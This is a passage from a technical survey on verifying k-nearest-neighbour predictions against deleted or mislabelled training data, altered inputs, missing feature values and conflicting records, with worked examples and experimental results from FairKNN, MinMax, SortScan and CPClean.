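Only 5.6 per cent of the Letter predictions were stable, against 71.8 per cent on HAR, although up to 1 per cent of the training set could be deleted in both cases. One reason is that Letter has more labels. It has about 731 training examples for each letter, so 190 deletions could remove 26 per cent of one letter's examples. On HAR, which has six labels, 97 deletions could remove only about 6 per cent of an average class.

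| Dataset | Budget as a share of the training set | Budget as a share of an average class | Stable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% | 3% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.3% | 3% | 36.0% |
| HAR | 1% | 6% | 71.8% |
| Digits | 1% | 10% | 80.0% |
| Letter | 1% | 26% | 5.6% |

Class size is only part of the explanation. The results for MNIST and CIFAR10 differ even though the budget is 3 per cent of a class for both, because photographs of different objects are much harder to separate by distance than handwritten digits.

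The tuned value of k also affects stability. With k = 1, all 191 nearest examples must have the same label for a prediction to be stable. With k = 500, the winning letter needs only 345 of the 690 nearest examples, as long as no other letter has more than 154, because it would still have 155 votes after 190 deletions. Having many labels makes this condition easier to meet, since the losing votes may be spread over 25 letters. Tuning probably chose a small k for Letter, since so few predictions were stable. Li and colleagues do not report the chosen values, or how many of their counterexamples worked by changing k.

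A result for n = 190 is also weak evidence about small budgets. Suppose k = 1, the 100 training examples nearest to a Letter test input all have the right label, and the next nearest has another label. The prediction is unstable at n = 190, but if k stays fixed at 1, overturning it takes at least 100 deletions. Reporting the largest budget for which each prediction is stable would make datasets easier to compare than reporting a single percentage.

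### Searches for other classifiers

The search is harder for most classifiers because testing each removal set requires retraining. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) avoids much of the retraining by estimating how deletions would change a model's output. Su and colleagues compared its two methods with greedy deletion for k-NN. Both methods returned a removal set for 90 per cent of the e-SNLI test inputs, but hardly any of these sets changed the label after retraining. Confirming an estimated counterexample requires running the classifier without the deleted examples, which the k-NN program of Li and colleagues does for every set before reporting it.

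Checking time also differs. Su and colleagues report 3 and 15 minutes per e-SNLI input for the two estimation methods and 5 minutes for a decision tree, all far slower than greedy deletion for k-NN.

Other searches change labels instead of deleting examples. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, study two-label classifiers trained with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. In their experiments, relabelling fewer than 2 per cent of the training examples was always enough to change a prediction. For k-NN with two labels and a fixed odd k, relabelling at most (k + 1)/2 examples is always enough, which is less than 2 per cent of the training set if k is below about 4 per cent of it.

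Su and colleagues have published their code, which covers deletions for fixed k. No one seems to have independently replicated the 2023 results for tuned k, or since written a program that can both certify and falsify such predictions.

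## Label errors combined with changes to the test input

The searches in the previous section changed the training data and kept the test input fixed, but a decision about a person can raise doubts about both. A woman who is refused a loan may ask whether the lender would have accepted a man with the same finances, and whether some past refusals in the training data were biased. FairKNN, a verifier by Li and colleagues, handles both questions together and accounts for the tuning of k.

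### The fairness properties

FairKNN works with three properties of a prediction for an input x. Some features, such as sex or race, count as protected attributes.

- Individual fairness: the label stays the same for any input that differs from x only in protected attributes.
- ε-fairness: the label also stays the same if the other numerical features change at the same time, each by at most ε.
- Label-flipping fairness: the label stays the same if up to n training labels are wrong and somebody corrects them.

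The first two are forms of test-time robustness, and the third is stability under label flips. Write Δ(x) for the set that contains x and all the altered inputs. The combined property is then

L(T′)(x′) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in N_n(T) and every x′ in Δ(x),

where N_n(T) allows only label flips. With 48,842 training examples, two labels and n = 50, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible corrected training sets, and if ε is above zero there can be infinitely many inputs to try on each.

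### Two guarantees that do not combine

Suppose a lender uses k-NN with k fixed at 3 and two features, a credit score and sex. The distance between two people is the difference in their scores, plus 1 if their sex differs. The applicant is a woman with a score of 5.

| Past applicant | Score | Sex | Decision | Distance from the applicant | Distance if she were a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.1 | Woman | Refused | 0.1 | 1.1 |
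| Q | 5.2 | Woman | Refused | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| R | 5.4 | Woman | Refused | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| S | 5.5 | Man | Accepted | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| U | 8.0 | Man | Accepted | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Her three nearest neighbours are P, Q and R, so the classifier refuses her by three votes to none. The next table shows what happens if her recorded sex changes, if the refusal of P was a mistake, or both.

| | Sex as recorded | Sex changed |
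|---|---|---|
| Labels as recorded | Refused, 3–0 | Refused, 2–1 |
| P should have been accepted | Refused, 2–1 | Accepted, 2–1 |

No single label flip overturns the refusal, and neither does changing her sex. A verifier could correctly certify each claim separately. But if one refusal in the training data were corrected, a man with her score would get the loan. Each change reduces the vote margin, and together they reverse the result.

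When k is fixed and only a protected attribute of the test input varies, counting votes is enough to determine exactly whether label errors and the change in input can together alter the prediction. A program sorts the training examples once for each value of the attribute and checks that the predicted label is always the same and that n label flips cannot change it. Approximation is necessary when the other features may also vary or when k depends on the labels.

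### From distances to possible neighbours

Label flips do not move any training example, so only the change to the input affects which examples are near. FairKNN bounds each distance with an interval, as NAVe does. If x_i and t_i are the i-th features of the input and a training example, and the input's feature may change by up to ε_i, the Euclidean distance always lies between

√(Σ max(|x_i − t_i| − ε_i, 0)²) and √(Σ (|x_i − t_i| + ε_i)²).

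For example, if a test input differs from a training point by 3 in one feature and 0.5 in the other, and each feature of the test input may change by up to 1, the distance between them lies between √(2² + 0²) = 2 and √(4² + 1.5²) ≈ 4.27.

The program then takes the k-th smallest of the upper bounds. At least k examples are always within that distance, so an example whose lower bound is greater can never be among the k nearest. All the others are possible neighbours.

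In the loan example, the intervals are [0.1, 1.1] for P, [0.2, 1.2] for Q, [0.4, 1.4] for R, [0.5, 1.5] for S and [3, 4] for U. The third smallest upper bound is 1.4, which rules out U and leaves P, Q, R and S.

### From possible neighbours to possible labels

Let y be the predicted label, s the number of possible neighbours with any other label, and r the number with the most common of those labels. In the worst case, all s of them vote, which leaves k − s votes for y. The n label flips then turn votes for y into votes for its strongest rival. FairKNN certifies the prediction for this k if y still wins:

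k − s − n > r + n.

For the loan applicant, s and r are both 1. With n = 0 the condition is 2 > 1, so FairKNN certifies the refusal against a change of sex. With n = 1 the condition becomes 1 > 2, which is false. If her sex stays fixed, s and r are both 0 and the condition for n = 1 is 2 > 1, so flipping one label cannot change the refusal.

The condition can fail for a stable prediction because some possible neighbours can never vote together. Suppose there are three As at 0 and one B at each of −2 and 2, the input is at 0 and may move by up to 1.2, and k = 3. The input can move closer to either B than to the As, but not to both Bs at once, so at most one B votes and A always wins. But both Bs are possible neighbours, so the program allows for a vote of two Bs and one A and cannot certify the prediction, even with n = 0.

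### How label flips affect tuning

Cross-validation doesn't use the test input, so only the label flips matter at this stage. FairKNN bounds the error of each candidate k and discards those that cannot have the lowest error, as the 2022 method does for deletions. The calculation is simpler than for deletions because flips don't change the neighbours of a held-out example or the size of its fold.

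For k = 5 and n = 1, suppose a held-out example is labelled A. If its neighbours are labelled A A A B B, the prediction is right, but one flip could make it wrong. If they are labelled A B B B B, the prediction is certain to be wrong, because at least three Bs remain after any single flip.

With three or more labels, the flips may have to be spread over several rival labels, as with deletions. Li and colleagues work out how to spread them with a small linear programme (an optimisation problem with linear constraints), and use two quick tests to avoid solving it when no solution can exist.

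The error bounds are uninformative when k is less than 2n, because n flips can then give any label a majority. No held-out example is certain to be wrong, so the lower bound on the error is zero and the program can never discard that k. The vote check for x also fails for that k, whatever the neighbours' labels are. FairKNN therefore cannot certify any prediction if the candidates include a k below 2n. With n = 50, every candidate must be at least 100. Li and colleagues do not list the candidates they used, but if their experiments followed the published algorithm, the certificates they report required every candidate to be at least 2n.

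The published algorithm also has a gap, because it flips the labels of the examples that vote on a held-out example but never the held-out example's own label. Suppose it finds that k = 101 makes at most 30 errors and k = 201 makes at least 31, so it discards k = 201. Correcting the label of one held-out example that k = 101 gets right and k = 201 gets wrong could raise the first count to 31 and lower the second to 30. Widening each bound by n errors in both directions would close the gap. On the largest dataset in the experiments, n errors would change the error rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

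### Certification rates

Li and colleagues tested FairKNN on six datasets common in fairness research: German and Compas, which the NAVe experiments also used, and Salary (salary levels), Student (school performance), Default (loan defaults) and Adult (earnings). They set ε to 1 per cent of each feature's range. The last three columns give the share of test predictions that FairKNN certified.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Examples | n | Label flips only | Flips and protected attribute | Flips and ε-fairness |
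|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, gender | 52 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Student, gender | 649 | 1 | 60.0% | 44.6% | 32.3% |
| German, gender | 1,000 | 10 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Compas, race | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Compas, gender | 10,500 | 10 | 95.0% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Default, gender | 30,000 | 50 | 83.2% | 73.3% | 64.4% |
| Adult, race | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% | 65.3% | 53.5% |
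| Adult, gender | 48,842 | 50 | 76.2% | 52.5% | 43.6% |

The average time per input ranged from 0.2 seconds on the small datasets to 5.3 seconds on Adult.

With the labels fixed, NAVe certified 64.7 per cent for race on Compas, close to the 62.4 per cent that FairKNN certified when it also allowed ten label flips. On German, NAVe certified 83.8 per cent for gender and FairKNN only 44.0 per cent, so label errors seem to do more harm there than changes to the test input. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments prepared the data differently and may have used different values of k.

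The test sets were probably small. The published percentages are consistent with 6 test inputs for Salary, 65 for Student, 100 for German and 101 for each of the others. Each Salary input therefore accounts for about 17 percentage points, and differences of a few points on the larger datasets could be due to chance.

### What an inconclusive result means

FairKNN does not search for counterexamples, so an "unknown" result does not show that a prediction is unfair. On the two smallest datasets, Li and colleagues could try every case and count the stable predictions that FairKNN had missed.

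| Dataset and changes | Stable, by enumeration | Certified | Time for enumeration | Time for FairKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, label flips | 50.0% | 33.3% | 1.7 s | 0.2 s |
| Salary, flips and gender | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.5 s | 0.2 s |
| Student, label flips | 70.8% | 60.0% | 23.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Student, flips and gender | 58.5% | 44.6% | 25.2 s | 0.2 s |

On average, FairKNN certified 82 per cent of the predictions that enumeration showed to be stable. On Student, about a quarter of the "unknown" predictions were stable, and the rest could be overturned.

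Both comparisons use n = 1. With a larger n, FairKNN may miss more of the stable predictions, because its error bounds lose precision in the same way as those for deletions. For the four larger datasets, the certified share is a lower bound, so the true share is between 95 and 100 per cent for Compas with label flips alone, and between 43.6 and 100 per cent for Adult with gender and ε-fairness.

### When the stable prediction is itself biased

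One objection to calling this property fairness is that it takes the current prediction as its reference point, so a certificate for an unjust prediction shows that the prediction will stay unjust.

Consistent bias in the labels can even make a prediction easier to certify. Suppose the lender's records contain 20 women with scores close to the applicant's, all of them wrongly refused, and no man within three points of her. With k fixed at 15, the vote is 15–0 for refusal whether the applicant is a woman or a man. Flipping seven labels would not change the outcome, so the refusal would be certified for n = 7 and a change of sex. However, the guarantee does not apply here, because it assumes at most seven wrong labels and there are 20.

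The budgets in the experiments were small, given that Li and colleagues describe the problem as systematic mislabelling of a minority group. Ten labels on Compas are about one in a thousand. If courts or police treated a whole group more harshly, far more labels than that could be wrong.

Changing the protected attribute has a similar limitation, because it leaves the person's other features unchanged. If women in the data tend to have different occupations or shorter credit histories, those features can bias the predictions even when the recorded sex has no effect. A classifier that refused everybody would also pass all three tests.

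With a certificate, the lender can still answer a narrower complaint by telling an applicant that neither her recorded sex nor any n mistakes in past decisions determined the result. If the prediction is unstable, someone should review it before acting on it. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) consider when such instability should stop people from trusting a model's output. Using an exact analysis of linear models with label errors, they found many predictions that depended on which version of the data was right. The errors the analyst considered possible determined which predictions these were and whether some groups had more of them.

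FairKNN lets any n labels be wrong, in either direction and for any group. An analyst who suspects only that women were wrongly refused could allow only flips from refusal to acceptance for women. With two labels and k fixed, label errors could not overturn an acceptance, because corrections could only add votes for acceptance. The analysis could concentrate on refusals and allow more wrong labels.

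Certification rates are also weak evidence of how a system treats different groups. When both race and gender could vary, along with the labels and the other features, FairKNN certified 66.7 per cent of predictions for non-white women on Adult and between 33.3 and 35.3 per cent for the other three groups. Li and colleagues suggest that people in small groups have more distant neighbours, so a small change to the input affects them less. Chance alone may explain the difference, because the published averages are consistent with a test set containing only three non-white women, two of whom had certified predictions.

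Biased labels can also be repaired before training. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) replaces noisy labels using those of nearby examples, and finds that noisier labels require more neighbours. This can correct scattered mistakes, but it would leave the 20 refused women's labels unchanged, because their neighbours' labels are wrong in the same way. The paper also warns that practitioners might assume a corrected model is fair without auditing it.

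### Work since 2023

No later method seems to certify ordinary k-NN against label errors and input changes together. Progress on k-NN has been in handling input changes. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) gives a verifier that is sound and complete for these changes. It divides the region around the input into boxes and uses a graph to track which training examples can be closer to the input than others. This method would settle the case with a B on each side, which intervals leave undecided, but it treats the training labels as fixed.

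Work on combined changes has mostly concerned other classifiers. *FullCert* (2024) bounds how altered training data can affect a neural network and combines this with bounds for an altered input. *RAB* (2020) covers a version of k-NN. It protects against backdoor attacks by averaging predictions over random noise, and for k-NN it computes this average exactly, without training many noisy copies. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, which may give different labels from plain k-NN.

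*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives the most general treatment. It sets separate limits on the number of altered training examples, the changes to each one's features and label, and the change to the test input. A prediction's robustness region is the set of all combinations of limits under which the prediction stays the same. In the loan example, the region includes one label flip alone and a change of sex alone, but not the two together. The guarantees apply to a vote among many classifiers (10,000 for MNIST) trained on random, noisy samples. The experiments combine altered training features with either altered labels or an altered test input, but they do not combine label errors with input changes.

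For k-NN with a fixed k, exact verification against combined label errors and input changes may be possible. The number of label flips that a prediction can survive depends only on the smallest vote margin anywhere in the region around the input. An exact input verifier could therefore handle both kinds of change if it computed this margin as well as checking whether the label changes.

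## Missing or doubtful feature values

FairKNN lets the features of the test input vary and keeps those of the training examples fixed. But the training features are often doubtful too. A program that collects product pages may have missed a brand name, or a record may contain a postcode that does not exist in the city it lists. The owner of the data can then list the possible values for each doubtful record without knowing which is right.

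*Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes such a training set as N pairs (C_i, y_i), where C_i is a finite list of candidate feature vectors for the i-th record and y_i is its label. A complete record has one candidate. A possible world is a complete training set formed by taking one candidate from each list. If 100 records have five candidates each, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible worlds.

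A prediction for x is certain if every possible world D gives the same label y:

L(D)(x) = y for every possible world D.

This is the definition of stability with the possible worlds in place of N_n(T), except that there is no original training set to compare the others with, because nobody knows which world is true. If a prediction is certain, finding the missing values cannot change it.

The idea of a certain prediction comes from database theory. Suppose a table gives John's age as 32 and Anna's as 29, but Kevin's age is missing. A query for everyone under 30 returns Anna whatever Kevin's age is, so Anna is a "certain answer". Kevin is in the result only in some possible worlds, that is, for some values of his age. Similarly, a classifier's prediction is certain if it is the same in every possible world.

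### Listed alternatives instead of a change budget

A change budget limits only how many examples may change, whereas candidate lists specify which examples may vary and what they may become, with no limit on how many vary at once. With k = 5, three arbitrary replacements can overturn any prediction. With candidate lists, a prediction can be certain even if every record has a missing value, for instance if all the examples labelled A stay closer to x than all those labelled B whichever candidates are right. But a single doubtful record can also make a prediction uncertain.

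The lists can also differ between records, whereas under the gap condition for small movements, every training example can move in any direction up to a limit.

### MinMax needs only two worlds

With two labels and an odd k, two possible worlds are enough to settle whether a prediction is certain. Karlaš and colleagues call their algorithm MinMax. For each label l, it builds the world that favours l most:

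1. Put every example with label l at its candidate nearest to x.
2. Put every other example at its candidate farthest from x.
3. Run k-NN once on the result.

If the two worlds give the same label, the prediction is certain. If they give different labels, it is not.

In a small example, there are four training examples with one feature each, the input is at 0, and k = 3. Each training example has two candidate positions, so there are 16 possible worlds.

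| Example | Label | Candidate positions | World that favours A | World that favours B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 1 or 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Q | A | 2 or 7 | 2 | 7 |
| R | B | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 |
| S | B | 5 or 8 | 8 | 5 |

In the world that favours A, the three nearest examples are P, Q and R, and A wins by two votes to one. In the world that favours B, the nearest three are R, S and P, and B wins by two votes to one, so the prediction is not certain.

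Now suppose we learn that S is at 8. The world that favours B then has R at 3, P at 6, Q at 7 and S at 8, so the prediction there is also A. The prediction is therefore certain, even though the positions of P, Q and R are still unknown.

The method works because any world in which l wins can be turned into the world that favours l most, one example at a time, without l losing a vote. Moving an l-example closer either leaves the set of voters unchanged or brings that example into it. Moving an example with the other label away either leaves the voters unchanged or replaces that example with the next nearest one. With two labels, l wins whenever it has more than half the votes, so it still wins after all the moves. Therefore, if l loses in the world that favours it most, it loses in every world.

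This argument fails with three labels, because l can keep all its votes and still lose to a label that gains some. Suppose k = 7 and, in some world, A has three votes, B two and C two, so A wins. To favour A, MinMax moves the two Bs to their farthest candidates. If two Cs with known positions take their places, C wins by four votes to three, and MinMax would wrongly report that A cannot win. *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Fan and Koutris, 2022) gives a linear-time check that works for any number of labels.

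If each of the N examples has M candidates, MinMax computes NM distances and then finds the k nearest examples twice. For 10,000 examples with ten candidates each, it computes 100,000 distances.

NAVe's distance bounds can be too loose because all the distances depend on the same input, so they may not all be able to reach their extremes at once. When feature values are missing or doubtful, each record takes its value independently of the others, so any combination of extremes is possible and the answer is exact.

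### Counting the worlds behind each label

When a prediction is uncertain, the next question is how many worlds support each label. A label that wins in one world out of a million is a different matter from one that wins in half of them. Karlaš and colleagues count the worlds without listing them, using an algorithm called SortScan:

1. Compute the distance from x to every candidate of every example, and sort the candidates from farthest to nearest.
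2. Go through this list. For each example j, keep a count a_j of its candidates that are farther away than the current one.
3. Count the worlds in which the current candidate is the k-th nearest example. In those worlds, k − 1 of the other examples are nearer and the rest are farther away. Example j has a_j ways to be farther and M − a_j ways to be nearer.
4. Split these worlds by how many votes each label gets.
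5. Add each number to the total for the label that wins that vote.

Every world has exactly one k-th nearest example, so the totals count each world once.

For the fourth step, the program handles each label separately. Let F(c, j) be the number of ways in which exactly c of the first j examples with that label are nearer than the current candidate. Example j is either farther away or nearer, so

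F(c, j) = a_j F(c, j − 1) + (M − a_j) F(c − 1, j − 1).

This count excludes the current candidate's example, which always adds one vote for its label. Multiplying the results for each label gives the number of worlds with a particular vote tally.

Take the candidate P at 6 in the example. Q has one way to be nearer (2) and one to be farther (7). R is nearer at either of its positions, and S has one way to be nearer (5) and one to be farther (8). P is third nearest if exactly two of the others are nearer. This happens with Q and R in two worlds, where A wins, and with R and S in two more, where B wins. The full scan gives:

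| Third-nearest example | Worlds in which A wins | Worlds in which B wins |
|---|---|---|
| S at 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q at 7 | 4 | 0 |
| P at 6 | 2 | 2 |
| S at 5 | 0 | 4 |
| R at 4 | 2 | 0 |
| R at 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Q at 2 or P at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

If k and the number of labels are fixed, a simple version takes time proportional to N²M, because it repeats the counting for each of the NM candidates. Only one of the counts a_j changes from one candidate to the next, so a faster version stores partial results in a binary tree and updates only the branch above the example whose count changed. This takes time proportional to NM log(NM).

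The number of possible vote tallies grows quickly with the number of labels. With k = 3, there are 220 tallies for ten labels and about 167 million for 1,000. A third version avoids listing them by fixing only the winner's number of votes and counting the ways every rival can get fewer. Its running time grows with the square of the number of labels.

SortScan can also check whether a prediction is certain for any number of labels, since it is certain exactly when the same label wins in all the worlds.

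### CPClean chooses which record to check next

Looking up a missing value can take a person several minutes, and many missing values don't affect the predictions. CPClean, also by Karlaš and colleagues, uses the counts to choose which records a person should look up first. It needs a validation set, a separate collection of inputs with no missing values.

The program measures uncertainty by entropy. If a share p_y of the worlds gives label y to an input, the entropy is

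−Σ p_y log p_y.

This is zero when the prediction is certain and largest when the worlds divide equally among the labels. CPClean then repeats the following steps:

1. Stop if the predictions for all validation inputs are certain.
2. For each doubtful record, assume in turn that each of its candidates is the true one, and compute the average entropy over the validation inputs.
3. Average the results over the record's candidates, treating them as equally likely.
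4. Ask a person for the true value of the record with the lowest result.

In the example with four records and a single input, the entropy starts at 0.95 bits. Looking up S would reduce it to 0.41 on average, because A becomes certain if S is at 8. Looking up P or Q would reduce it only to 0.91, and looking up R would not reduce it at all, because its two positions lead to the same predictions. CPClean therefore selects S to look up.

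Once the program stops, every remaining world gives the same predictions on the validation set as the true world, and so the same validation accuracy. The user can pick any of these worlds and leave the other records as they are. The procedure does not require labels for the validation inputs.

Finding the shortest possible series of questions is NP-hard, so CPClean picks one record at a time. Karlaš and colleagues prove that after T questions it has gathered at least a share

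1 − e^(−T/(θt′))

of the information that the best t records would give. Here θ is 1 divided by the most information that any single record gives, and t′ is t times the smaller of log M and the logarithm of the number of labels. The guarantee is weak when no record matters much alone. Suppose there are two labels and the most informative record gives 0.01 units, on a scale where settling an even choice between two labels gives 0.69. With T = t = 100, the formula guarantees only 1.4 per cent of the best possible result. The case for CPClean therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

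### The experiments with CPClean

The published version of the paper tests CPClean on six datasets with k = 3 and Euclidean distance. Karlaš and colleagues removed a fifth of the values from five complete datasets, once at random and once "systematically", making values in the more important features more likely to disappear, as when people with high incomes leave the income question blank. The sixth dataset, BabyProduct, has about 4,000 products, with some values already missing, and is used to predict whether a product's price is high or low. The researchers found the missing brands by searching the web for the product names, which took about two minutes per record.

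For a missing number, the candidates were the minimum, 25th percentile, mean, 75th percentile and maximum of its column, and the predictions of five models. For a missing category, the candidates were all the values in the column and the predictions of two models. To simulate a person's answer, the program chose the candidate closest to the true value.

The baseline replaced each missing value with the column's mean or most common value. The "gap" in the table is the difference in test accuracy between this baseline and the true data. BoostClean automatically selects and combines several ways of filling in values, based on their validation accuracy. The last column is for a version of CPClean that stops early, when cleaning another 10 per cent of the training data raises validation accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Figures in brackets are the share of doubtful records that CPClean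 selected for cleaning. In all rows except BabyProduct, the values were missing systematically.

| Dataset | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, true data | Gap closed by BoostClean | Gap closed by CPClean | CPClean, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme | 79.6% | 93.3% | 10% | 100% (54%) | 96% (20%) |
| Bank | 64.1% | 76.7% | 0% | 103% (83%) | 99% (80%) |
| Puma | 62.7% | 73.3% | 0% | 93% (68%) | 72% (40%) |
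| Nursery | 57.2% | 99.5% | 1% | 93% (28%) | 93% (28%) |
| Sick | 92.8% | 94.5% | 58% | 133% (20%) | 142% (10%) |
| BabyProduct | 66.2% | 84.2% | 11% | 100% (100%) | 90% (50%) |

A method can close more than 100 per cent of the gap because another possible world may happen to give better predictions on the test inputs than the true one.

Karlaš and colleagues report that, across the five systematic cases, CPClean with early stopping closed an average of 100 per cent of the gap after cleaning 36 per cent of the doubtful records, while BoostClean closed 14 per cent. The 100 per cent figure depends heavily on Sick, where the whole gap is only 1.7 percentage points. Without Sick, CPClean's average is 90 per cent.

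The comparison with BoostClean is also weak evidence of how well CPClean chooses its questions, because CPClean gets true answers from a person and BoostClean gets none. A fairer test is to ask the same person about records picked at random. On Bank, after half the data had been cleaned, random picking had closed about 50 per cent of the gap and CPClean almost 80 per cent. This advantage is clear, but much smaller than the one in the headline figures.

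When values were missing at random, the largest possible gain was 3.5 percentage points, compared with 42.3 when they were missing systematically. BoostClean did about as well as CPClean on most datasets in the random setting. HoloClean, which looks for the most likely value of each missing entry without considering the classifier, often did worse than the baseline in both settings.

On BabyProduct, CPClean needed the true values for every doubtful record before all the validation predictions became certain. The brand column has 60 values, and a missing brand could be any of them. Longer candidate lists are more likely to include the true value, but they make certainty harder to reach. Stopping early halved the work on this dataset, but it no longer guarantees that every validation prediction is certain, and it requires labels for the validation inputs.

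A further version of SortScan that reuses results between counts took 35 seconds to choose each record on BabyProduct and 2 to 9 seconds on the other five datasets. The simple version took more than an hour per record on all six. To save time, the program estimated the entropy from a random sample of 32 validation inputs.

The guarantee covers only the validation inputs, so predictions for new inputs may still be uncertain. With a smaller validation set, CPClean stops sooner but may close less of the test gap. In these experiments, the results levelled off at about 1,000 validation inputs.

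### When the true value is not on the list

A prediction reported as certain is only as reliable as the candidate lists. If the list for S contains only 8 and 9, MinMax reports that A is certain. But if S is really at 5 and P at 6, the correct data give B. The proof is valid only for worlds built from the candidate lists, and the true world is not one of them because 5 is not on the list for S.

A short list of candidate values for a numerical feature is likely to miss the true value, because it cannot include every value in a range. Suppose the input is a person aged 40, a training record has no age, and the listed candidates are 0, 25, 45, 70 and 100. If the true age lies between 0 and 100, the list includes the age farthest from 40, which is 100. But the nearest listed age is 45, and the true age could be exactly 40. The record could then be closer to the input than it would be with any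 of the candidate ages, so a prediction that MinMax reports as certain could be wrong.

The yes-or-no question can still be answered, because MinMax uses only the nearest and farthest possible positions of each example, which a program can compute directly from the range, here 40 and 100. Fan and Koutris prove that a linear-time check remains exact for ranges with infinitely many values, provided that the smallest and largest distances are easy to compute, as they are for Euclidean distance. SortScan cannot handle such ranges because it needs a finite number of worlds to count.

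The counts also depend on which candidate values are listed. In the four-record example, B wins in 6 of 16 worlds, or 37.5 per cent. Adding 9 and 10 to the candidates for S would halve that share without any new information about S. The share is a probability only if the candidates are equally likely and the records are independent. Whether a prediction is certain does not depend on how likely the worlds are, as long as the true world is among them.

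If constraints link the records, some combinations of candidate values may be impossible. A prediction that is certain across all combinations remains certain when the impossible ones are excluded, but MinMax may miss predictions that are certain only across the possible ones.

### Uncertain labels, scaling and tuning

Karlaš and colleagues assume that every label is correct. With two labels and an odd k, the proof of MinMax suggests a simple way to allow for label errors. The world that favours the rival label also gives the winner the fewest votes of any world. If the winner leads there by more than 2n votes, flipping n labels cannot change the prediction in any world. In the example with S at 8, A leads by only one vote in the world that favours B, so the prediction is certain, but a single wrong label could change it.

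The distance to each record must also not depend on the missing values of other records. Standardising the features can break this condition, as it can when records are deleted. Computing the scale from complete records only, and keeping it fixed, avoids the problem.

Missing values can also change which k cross-validation selects, if k is chosen that way. As with QuickCertify, running MinMax for every candidate k and checking that the label is always the same would be sound but would miss some predictions that are certain.

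### The same question for other models

No one seems to have published a better algorithm for k-NN with missing feature values between 2024 and 2026, but researchers have extended the idea to other models. *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) gives a polynomial-time check for naive Bayes, a classifier that combines the evidence from each feature separately. It also studies an attacker who deletes individual values from a complete training set to make predictions uncertain. Finding the best attack on one input takes polynomial time, but the problem is NP-complete for several inputs. The k-NN insertion attacks of Vartanian et al. likewise become hard to compute when there are many targets.

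Zhen, Aryal and colleagues (2024), in *Certain and Approximately Certain Models for Statistical Learning*, point out that each earlier method handles only classification and a single type of model. They look for a "certain model", which has the lowest training error in every possible world. For a support vector machine, for example, one exists if the incomplete examples stay well away from the boundary whatever their missing values are. This condition is stricter than that for a certain prediction, which requires only that the models from all the worlds agree on one input. But when a certain model exists, it determines the predictions for all inputs. Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that certain models may be rare, so they also accept models that are close to the best in every world.

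Requiring exactly the same prediction in every possible world is too strict for models that predict numbers. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) instead addresses the range between the lowest and highest predictions across all possible worlds. A k-NN version for numerical predictions would be simple if only the outcomes were uncertain, since the average of the neighbours' values is lowest when each value is lowest. Uncertain features can change which points are neighbours, and MinMax does not carry over directly because there are no longer just two labels to favour.

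## Conflicting records and when verification becomes intractable

When feature values are missing, each record can take any of its candidate values regardless of the others. But keeping one record can rule out another when the two contradict each other. Such conflicts often arise from merging several data sources. For instance, two hospitals may hold different ages for the same patient, and at most one can be right.

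A functional dependency is a rule that records which agree on one set of attributes must also agree on another. The rule A → B means that any two records with the same value of A must have the same value of B. Livshits, Kimelfeld and Wijsen (2020), in *Counting subset repairs with functional dependencies*, use a table of traffic-camera records with two such rules:

- number plate, state → make of car
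- time, number plate, state → police department

Under the second rule, two departments cannot record the same car at the same time. All nine records in the table have the same Californian plate, but two give the make as Acura, three as Honda, three as Mazda and one as Nissan. Two of the Mazda records also list the car in Los Angeles and Houston at the same time.

A repair is a maximal subset of the records that breaks no rule: adding back any other record would break one. This table has five repairs. One keeps both Acura records, one keeps all three Honda records and one keeps the Nissan record. The other two each keep the undisputed Mazda record and one of the two Mazda records that conflict with each other. A repair need not be the largest consistent subset, so the single Nissan record is as much a repair as the three Honda records.

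Fan and Koutris treat each repair as a possible world. A prediction is then certain if k-NN gives the same label on every repair.

### A prediction that survives all four repairs

In an example from Fan and Koutris, the only rule is A → B, the input is at (0, 0) and k = 3. Distance is Euclidean, with A and B as coordinates.

| Record | A | B | Label | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
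| t₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| t₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.24 |
| t₃ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| t₄ | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5.39 |
| t₅ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.16 |
| t₆ | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.47 |

Record t₁ conflicts with t₂, and t₃ conflicts with t₄. A repair keeps one record from each pair, along with t₅ and t₆, so there are four repairs.

| Repair | Three nearest | Their labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁, t₃, t₅, t₆ | t₁, t₃, t₅ | 0, 2, 0 | 0 |
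| t₁, t₄, t₅, t₆ | t₁, t₅, t₆ | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |
| t₂, t₃, t₅, t₆ | t₃, t₂, t₅ | 2, 0, 0 | 0 |
| t₂, t₄, t₅, t₆ | t₂, t₅, t₆ | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |

The prediction is certain, although label 0 never wins by more than one vote.

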